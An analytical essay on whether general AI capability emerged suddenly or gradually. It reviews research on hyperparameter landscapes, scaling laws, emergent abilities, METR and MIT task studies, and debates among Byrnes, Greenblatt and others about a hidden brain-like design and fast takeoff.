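Good settings become easier to find as networks grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues searched at random for good settings for language models of different sizes. They counted a setting as good if its error was within 0.1 bits per character of the best. The share of good settings was 7.9% for a model with 4 million weights and 28.1% for one with 134 million. A random search would therefore need about 13 tries on average for the small model and fewer than four for the large one.

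The effective number of settings also fell, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change makes much difference. In a bowl with γ such directions,

share of settings within Δ of the best error ∝ Δ^(γ/2)

Halving Δ leaves an eighth of the good settings when there are six effective directions, and about 71% when there is one. Lourie and colleagues found that γ, the number of effective directions, dropped to about one in their larger models.

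Trying too few settings can therefore make a landscape look more chaotic than it is. When the team tried only four settings per size, they found no regular relationship between a model's size and its error. With 64 settings they could see one, and with 256 they could measure it accurately. They suggest that trying too few settings is why many researchers have found small experiments unreliable.

Lourie and colleagues then used the method to test whether normalisation should come before or after each part of a transformer layer. The original transformer had it after, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting it before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer using about as much computation as a handful of training runs with a billion weights. They judged the models by error, assuming that models trained on the same data with the same error have the same abilities.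 This assumption held on the tests they tried, but Sigmoid Attention is a likely exception.

Settings matter less in larger models, but the choice of architecture can matter more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates from historical systems that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance about 20,000-fold in nine years. It attributes a sevenfold gain to the transformer, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this progress by experiment, using an estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

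Researchers removed or replaced one modern component at a time in small transformers and found that most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

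Extending these trends to about 10²² operations, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between network size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with the budget. Together they account for about 10.4 of the total 11.7 doublings, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size the team tested.

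The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it extrapolates them to compute budgets far beyond those tested. Gundlach and colleagues also say that undiscovered "golden" settings might narrow the gap or change the trend. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers at large scale but have published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so the comparison may favour the transformer.

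If the trend is right, small experiments can lead researchers to choose the wrong design. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as an old one in small tests, but its relative efficiency triples each time the computation grows a hundredfold. With 100 times the computation, it is 1.5 times as efficient as the old one, and with a million times, 13.5 times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only at the smallest size would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues say that such designs may exist.

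Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Seven promising changes helped at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights, but their ranking changed. One went from seventh among all the models at the smaller size to first at the larger. The team trained most of these models only once, so some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance.

A lack of computing power may also explain why general capability once looked like a needle in a haystack. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trends to training runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the human retina would take a billion operations per second. At that speed, the smallest of these runs would take almost four months. Training a typical notable model of 2023, at about 10²² operations, would take more than 300,000 years.

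Researchers in the 1990s who were given the transformer design could have trained only a tiny one. It might have predicted text somewhat better than its rivals, but like them it would have failed almost any test of general capability. On the computers of the time, a good design and a bad one could both score close to zero, so the landscape would have looked flat even near designs that later worked. An early researcher could have accurately reported that near misses did nothing in experiments, even if the same designs would have worked with more computing power.

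### Are researchers describing the surroundings of a needle?

Researchers study designs that already work, and they publish successes more often than failures. They report that small changes to these designs have small effects on performance, but working designs might still be very rare.

Publication bias can't explain away the evidence against a strict needle in a haystack. If the transformer were such a needle, the variants that Narang and colleagues trained would have been useless. Their experiment also avoids much of this bias because they reported failures along with successes, as Zhao and colleagues did. Ying and colleagues trained every design in their space, so their results didn't leave out the failures.

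Good designs could still form a small island among all possible designs, because these studies sampled only regions that experts had already marked out. Ying and colleagues gave all their networks the same overall structure, made sure that their space included designs resembling two famous classifiers, and chose training settings that worked well on average for 50 random designs. The 2025 experiments by Lourie and colleagues covered ranges that practitioners might normally search. The share of good designs among all possible designs is presumably far smaller than the shares found in these regions.

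An island might also have essential parts that nobody thought to change. Suppose that every recipe in these experiments shares ten yes-or-no choices, and that all ten must be right. Only one in 1,024 combinations of those choices would work, but experiments that altered everything else would still find a smooth slope. To test for this, researchers have to remove the parts that look essential. For several well-known ingredients, there are systems that work without them:

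| Ingredient | What works without it |
|---|---|
| Attention | LSTMs, Mamba and the variant that blends nearby words |
| Residual connections | VGG-16 |
| Predicting the next piece of text | models that refine whole blocks of text |
| Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers | plain gradient descent, with the right settings |

The last row comes from work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, in which plain gradient descent came very close to matching Adam. The settings matter a lot, though. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when the model learned from more than 128 examples at a time.

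Each of these systems lacks one or two ingredients but keeps most of the others, so a recipe that lacked them all might still fail. If the parts depended on each other as Goertzel and Wigmore expected, the combined gain from several improvements should be larger than the separate gains multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was smaller. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a small modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured 7.9 times. The benefits of the improvements seem to overlap, so losing one matters less when the others are present. The team measured this only in small models, and losing an ingredient may matter more in larger ones.

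The LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, also suggests that the transformer was not an isolated design. If it had been, the best earlier designs should have been nearly useless. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM trained with the compute of a typical notable model of 2023 would match an early transformer trained with 1/352 as much. They cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, 352-fold growth takes about four years, and Olmo Hybrid's 1.5-fold advantage over Olmo 3 equals less than four months of growth.

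In practice, the delay without the transformer could have been longer. If the trend continues, the gap between LSTMs and transformers would be wider at the larger budgets of the leading models. An LSTM also has to process text in order, which makes its training harder to spread over many chips, so a very large run might take too long. Even so, a design that needs hundreds of times as much computation is very different from one that doesn't work at any budget.

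All the language models in these comparisons learned by gradient descent from large amounts of text. That may be essential, since Gan and Isola found that random guessing could not improve an untrained network. It still leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of architecture, because LSTMs, transformers, Mamba and their hybrids all learn this way. None of these teams pretrained a language model without gradients, so their results don't show whether a completely different way of learning would also work.

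## Does capability rise smoothly with scale?

Even if many recipes work, general capability could appear only above some threshold in scale. Researchers can look for a threshold by training networks that differ only in scale and comparing their performance.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

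L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from limited data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My favourite colour is" will end. Researchers find the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) by training many models of different sizes and choosing the values that best fit the results.

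Suppose that a and b are both one third, which is close to the values for real language models. Making the network eight times as large then halves the second term, and using eight times as much text halves the third. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so doing both takes 64 times as much. If E is 1.7 and the other two terms start at 0.2 each, the error falls like this:

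| Training computation | Error | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 64 times as much | 1.9 | 15% |
| 4,096 times as much | 1.8 | 17% |
| 262,144 times as much | 1.75 | 17.4% |

The error never drops suddenly and never stops falling, but each further gain is half as large and takes 64 times as much computation.

The formula predicts a model's error, which doesn't always track its ability. For example, Sigmoid Attention barely raised a model's error but removed nearly all the ability that Zhao and colleagues could detect.

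An average can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 1,000 separate skills, each all at once when the network reaches a certain size, and each skill lowers the average error by 0.0004. If those sizes are spread out, the error falls in steps too small to see, and the graph looks smooth even though the model learned each skill suddenly. Networks that learn parities, for instance, perform at chance for a long time before their error drops.

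A smooth error curve is evidence against a single threshold at which all skills appear. If most of the 1,000 skills appeared at the same model size, the error would fall by almost 0.4 there, which would be obvious. The curve is weaker evidence about skills that affect only a few words of text, such as getting the final answer to a long calculation right, so researchers have to test those skills directly.

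### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size on.

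Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every digit of an answer was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the GPT-3 models' scores rose gradually with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, came from two scoring methods. One required the answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

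A task with 20 steps shows how such a jump can arise. If a single mistake ruins the result and the steps are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

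The number of correct steps is a sum, like the score in OneMax, but completing the task requires every step to be right, so the chances for each step multiply, like the digits in Needle. The same series of models can therefore improve gradually on the first score and look almost like a needle landscape on the second. A model with 60% accuracy per step would complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some small models that had appeared to score zero did better than chance when tested on more questions.

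This explanation makes the jumps easier to predict, but they still matter. People who need a working program have little use for one with 18 of its 20 parts right. For them, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 99% per step turns a system that usually fails into one that usually works. Someone could have seen that change coming by measuring the accuracy per step instead of only completed tasks.

The steps in real work are often not independent, because a system can notice a mistake and correct it. If a model with 90% accuracy per step learns to catch and fix half its errors, its accuracy rises to 95%, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. A single new skill can therefore improve performance on many long tasks.

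Wei and colleagues had themselves pointed out that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and the remaining disagreement is about how many jumps it explains. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI at work, says only that apparent jumps may partly reflect how researchers score the tests. Strict scoring can explain a jump only if accuracy per step rises smoothly, and the parity experiments show that this isn't true of every skill. Researchers also often need to know which steps a task involves before they can give partial credit, and they may not know the steps for a skill that no model yet has.

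### Sudden surges or broad rises

Since 2025, research on this question has shifted from single tests to large collections of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's performance by its time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve for the model's chance of success against task length.

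A model's horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

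The steepness of METR's curve matters as much as where it crosses 50%. On a steep curve, models almost always complete tasks a little shorter than their horizon and almost always fail at longer ones. As the horizon grows past each group of tasks, the people who do those tasks see AI go quickly from useless to competent. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern "crashing waves". In a "rising tide", the curve is nearly flat, and models gradually improve at short and long tasks together.

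Mertens and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied which pattern is more common in ordinary work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced their results in April, and they published a revised version with more data in July.

They started with a US government database of 18,786 job tasks. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do the task. The July version covers 6,648 of the tasks. The team gave each example to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and limited answers to 700 words.

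People with at least six months of experience in the occupation judged the answers without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager could use the answer without edits. After removing unreliable responses, the team had more than 60,000 evaluations. The models' answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases. They were at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7% of cases and better in 27%.

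To measure steepness, Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope β is how much they change when a task takes ten times as long. It was −0.27 for the MIT data and −1.08 when the team applied the formula to METR's data. A model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would then do as follows on others:

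| Time a person needs | Slope in METR's data | Slope in the MIT data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 37% |

The workers' tasks therefore fit the rising tide much better than METR's do. In about half of the 22 occupation groups, task length made no statistically detectable difference to success. But even METR's slope is far from a needle landscape, because success falls gradually over a very wide range of task lengths.

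The two collections contain different kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and a single bug can make a program fail, as in the 20-step example. Many office tasks have no single right answer, so a small flaw in a report may not matter. Mertens and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the difference. They also calculated that workers' estimates of task length would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the flatter curve.

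The MIT design may still make long tasks look easier than they are. It leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or dealing with other people over several rounds, which give a system more chances to make mistakes. Also, few jobs that take several days can be finished in 700 words. The results are therefore better evidence about short written work than about whole projects.

The study also separates the effects of size and newer methods, which most comparisons of commercial models can't do. Models with more than 100 billion weights did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length. In this data, scale alone raised ability gradually but unevenly, and the broadest gains came with newer methods and whatever else developers changed between generations.

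Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks lasting about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to more than 70%. If the trend continued, the best models would succeed on 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because developers may not be able to keep increasing computation at the same rate.

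Goertzel predicted that AI systems would do very badly on unfamiliar tasks until they were almost complete, and then make a large jump. The models in the MIT study instead improved gradually across thousands of tasks, but the oldest dates from June 2023, so the study can't rule out an earlier jump. METR's measurements go back to 2019 and show fast progress that didn't depend on a final component. An exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released between then and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

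### Has progress accelerated?

A curve can be smooth and still get steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines progress since 2023 on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools

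Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. A flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so Epoch fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and tested how well it predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated this.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models, which developers began releasing in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. They started with a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steadily steepening curves predicted progress nearly as well, so it's unclear from this data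 whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

Around the time of the acceleration, developers used much more reinforcement learning after pretraining and gave models more computation while they answered, so the gains didn't come simply from larger networks. These changes were partly a new recipe and partly a new way to use scale. The jump therefore doesn't reveal a threshold in network size, though it does show that a change of method can make a whole class of models noticeably better within a few months.

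A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch suggests this is because recent training hasn't focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

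Individual releases can also seem to break a trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Compared with Anthropic's earlier models on its own index, Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two months. When outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared them with the best models from every company, Mythos was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so Todd thought it might have caught up. He also thought the company might have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount.

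OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for the latest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged collection contained relatively few tasks that they couldn't do. By May, it was warning that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability, although the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend.

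METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that in the original series the length of tasks models could complete doubled every four months. When models score near the top of a test, a flat curve may mean only that the test has no harder questions, so these longer tasks are needed to tell whether progress has slowed.

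### What current models can do

The leading general-purpose models now contribute to research in mathematics and physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the underlying model solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch in tests before its release. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

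In 30 hours, it also wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the human proof in the 1990s, but a computer-checked version must also include the steps mathematicians normally take for granted. As in the strictest version of the 20-step task, one wrong step would make the whole proof fail, but here the computer reports where it fails, so the model can repair it and try again.

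Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR (2026) considers Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But in the November tests that Newsroom America describes, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 tends to overestimate how new an idea is when it differs only slightly from existing work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

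High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Today's models are superhuman at some tasks and worse than a competent employee at others, so it is hard to say when general capability arrived. If it had been a needle in a haystack, there should have been an obvious difference between models before and after it was found. Instead, each generation of models could do more kinds of work than the last, and people still disagree about which generation, if any, first deserved to be called general.

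### Capability has no natural unit

Capability has no unit of measurement, unlike length or temperature. Someone who gets 60% on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 40%, but not necessarily one and a half times as good. The step from 40% to 60% might be much easier or harder than the step from 60% to 80%. Calling progress "smooth", "steady" or "accelerating" means comparing the sizes of steps, so these descriptions depend partly on how people choose to measure capability.

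Whether progress in time horizons looks smooth depends on the scale of the graph. If the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress, so on a graph in hours the latest release always looks like a large jump. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same size and progress is a straight line. Both graphs show the same data, which doesn't determine whether going from one minute to two is as big an improvement as going from one day to two.

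The MIT data has the same problem. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's four months. But the MIT curve is so flat that doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. A doubling every 2.7 months therefore amounts to a gain in success rate of roughly nine percentage points a year, which sounds much slower. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the gain in success rate for this reason.

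An index that combines many tests can't avoid the choice either. For its mathematics index, Epoch assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a is 1, raising the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and so does raising it from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the answers about as well but space the models differently.

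The choice of tests can create a bend in the trend. Even if ability rises steadily, scores will rise faster once models reach a new set of tests that separates them more sharply than the old one. METR's collection combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and many of the harder tests in Epoch's index focus on problems that reasoning models are good at. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the measurements. Because the three measures share this weakness, they don't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

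Even the order of two models can depend on the tests. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Todd's favourite measure is the revenue of AI companies, which does have a natural unit. He calculates that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so it measures how much people will pay for AI rather than how capable it is.

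Changing the units of a test score can stretch or squeeze the distances between models, but it can't change their order on that test or remove the models in between. It also can't create a slope where there is none. If every near miss scored exactly zero, any conversion of the scores would still give all of them the same value. The many levels of partial success since 2019 are therefore evidence against a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, whichever scale people use. However, a pass mark or a strict scoring rule can easily make a real slope look flat.

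Other conclusions depend on the units, including the claims that progress is linear or exponential, that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast, and that one release was a bigger step than another. Changing the units doesn't change the dates, so we can still measure how many months passed between a model that usually failed at a particular job and one that usually succeeded. That interval may matter more than the shape of the curve to anyone who has to prepare for more capable systems.

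## Could a much better design still lie undiscovered?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from neural networks trained by gradient descent, mostly on human-written text. Within this group, capability improves gradually across a wide range of designs, but a design outside it could still be much better.

The deceptive version of OneMax, which rewards wrong digits until every digit is right, shows why a much better undiscovered design is hard to rule out. With 20 digits, a climber gains one point at a time up to a score of 20, and the landscape looks smooth all the way. Getting every digit right scores 100, but every measurement taken during the climb would be the same if that design didn't exist. People who believe in a hidden peak therefore need other evidence, and most of them point to the human brain.

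### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that general intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. By his standard, an AGI should be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can, but he doesn't expect language models ever to manage it.

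His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks it starts out nearly random and learns almost everything. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered how uniform the cortex is. The opposing view is that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs, and that learning only adjusts them. Yudkowsky's 2002 account of intelligence as many interdependent organs was closer to this second view.

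The size of the human genome gives the first view some support. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 connections. Most of the wiring must therefore come from general rules and from learning. But 750 megabytes is a generous limit, large enough for either one simple algorithm or hundreds of separate tricks.

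Byrnes adds that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also thinks that powerful minds come from simple learning processes applied to complex data, but believes that AI developers have already found much the same process as evolution did. Both brains and language models learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to steer them. The developers were mostly not trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that few learning processes work well. If that is right, AI developers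 are already improving the same kind of design that the brain uses.

Byrnes thinks the resemblance is superficial, because language models learn by imitation. A model that often sees a phrase in a certain context will produce it in that context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling notices the confusion and asks about it. Byrnes also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created when they had no grammatical language to copy. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar.

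One reader objected that nobody has given an AI system a comparable chance. The children lived together and had much to gain from communicating, and the first human languages probably took centuries or millennia to develop. The reader also knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without other people to learn from. These points weaken the comparison, but they don't explain how the children managed with so little to imitate.

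The dispute is partly about how different a new paradigm would have to be from current AI. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Alexander argues that a future AGI would very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If it branched off after 2017, it would be close to today's models, and developers could reuse most of what they know. Byrnes expects AGI to branch off much earlier.

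### Why nobody has found it

We would expect many researchers to have looked for a design this valuable. Pope lists many alternatives that researchers have tried, including networks that edit their own weights, networks that train other networks, simulated evolution of architectures, and learning rules modelled on real nerve cells. Most worked less well than the standard approach.

How much these failures count depends on how much of the plausible space they covered. Suppose someone thinks a hidden peak is as likely as not, and that past searches would have found it with probability f if it existed. After the searches fail, the probability that it exists is

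(1 − f) / (2 − f)

The probability falls only from 50% to 47% if f is 10%, but to 9% if f is 90%. Nobody knows f, which is a large part of why people who have seen the same failures still disagree.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and Pearl's framework for cause and effect. He also argues that a problem can resist experts for a very long time and still have an elegant solution. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

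AI helped produce a proof in November 2026. The long wait is consistent with Byrnes's point, but AI's part in the proof is harder to reconcile with his forecast. He expected language models to remain research aids on a par with search engines and programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers.

A lack of computing power once kept researchers from seeing the value of good designs, but it couldn't explain why a much better, brain-like design is still undiscovered if Byrnes's estimate is right. He guesses that a brain-like system could learn from scratch with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so such a system would need at most 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, which are widely available AI chips, could do that in about 23 days at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this and would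 lack only the idea. Byrnes doesn't defend the estimate in the post, and it depends on contested opinions about what the brain computes.

### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes also expects that very little research will be needed to get from the new design's first impressive results to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He suggests between zero and 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect language models to reach superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

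This part of his argument most resembles the early view. He reasons that a system which can't copy human text has to work everything out for itself, so anything that would stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it can do those things, developers can give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies and merge what the copies learn. If they get stuck, they can consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

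His hidden peak could be an ordinary hill rather than a needle, with its lower slopes below the height that language models have already reached. Language models have raised the standard for what counts as impressive, so a rival method will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. A researcher halfway up the other hill would be making real progress, but to everyone else the work would look like a niche subject with a few enthusiasts.

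Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under Byrnes's post. He expects people to build a weak version of any new design before a complete one and to combine it with language models, so its benefits would add to the existing trend. He also expects the design to work first at enormous scale, so someone with a large cluster of chips would use a less efficient version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

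Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core idea implies that a capable system can be developed quickly either. He says someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet developers needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. The brain looks considerably more complicated to him.

The two also disagree about whether imitation would help a brain-like system. Byrnes imagines a person with an added module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard in similar situations, and thinks the module would interfere with her understanding. Greenblatt answers that people already learn a lot from each other's behaviour, whatever we call the process, and that a brain-like system could do the same with far more data than any person sees. Learning this way would make the system's early versions more useful and its rise more gradual.

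Greenblatt reads the history of board games differently too. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and programs that borrowed from human play had become quite strong before self-play overtook them. One version of AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of training, but that comparison covers only a single run that was already working. Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That factor is small compared with the growth of AI over the past decade, but large enough for the intermediate stages to be visible.

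Byrnes replied that language models correspond to the older Go programs, and the new design to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, under this comparison, language models would first do a substantial share of human work, and the new design would then overtake them using vast resources. The change would be large, but a small group with few resources could not bring it about.

Another reader proposed a middle position, in which the brain might depend on perhaps 20 separate innovations, each useful on its own and hard to discover. Developers with a few of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and still have years of research ahead. Byrnes says he can't see what would keep a system at that stage after hundreds of person-years of experiments. His estimate of 30 person-years for the last step is the weakest part of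 his case, because current knowledge of the cortex fits the 20 innovations equally well.

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a roughly 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before extremely advanced superintelligence. He thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the chance of such a jump.

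He also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against the sudden story, because heavy investment along the way is to be expected if progress is gradual but not if it depends on a hidden breakthrough. He put the strength of this evidence at about two to one. Someone who had been 90% confident in the sudden story should then be 82% confident, so this evidence alone gives a firm believer little reason to abandon it.

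### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. The main analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of it can never do certain computations, however long it runs.

Ruthenis thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. People can form a new concept, treat it as a single object and build further concepts on it, as when a chess player thinks of a long series of moves as one strategy. With pen and paper to extend their memory, they may be able to model anything in the universe. Any mind that works in a world larger than itself would need the same ability, because it can't know in advance which concepts it will need.

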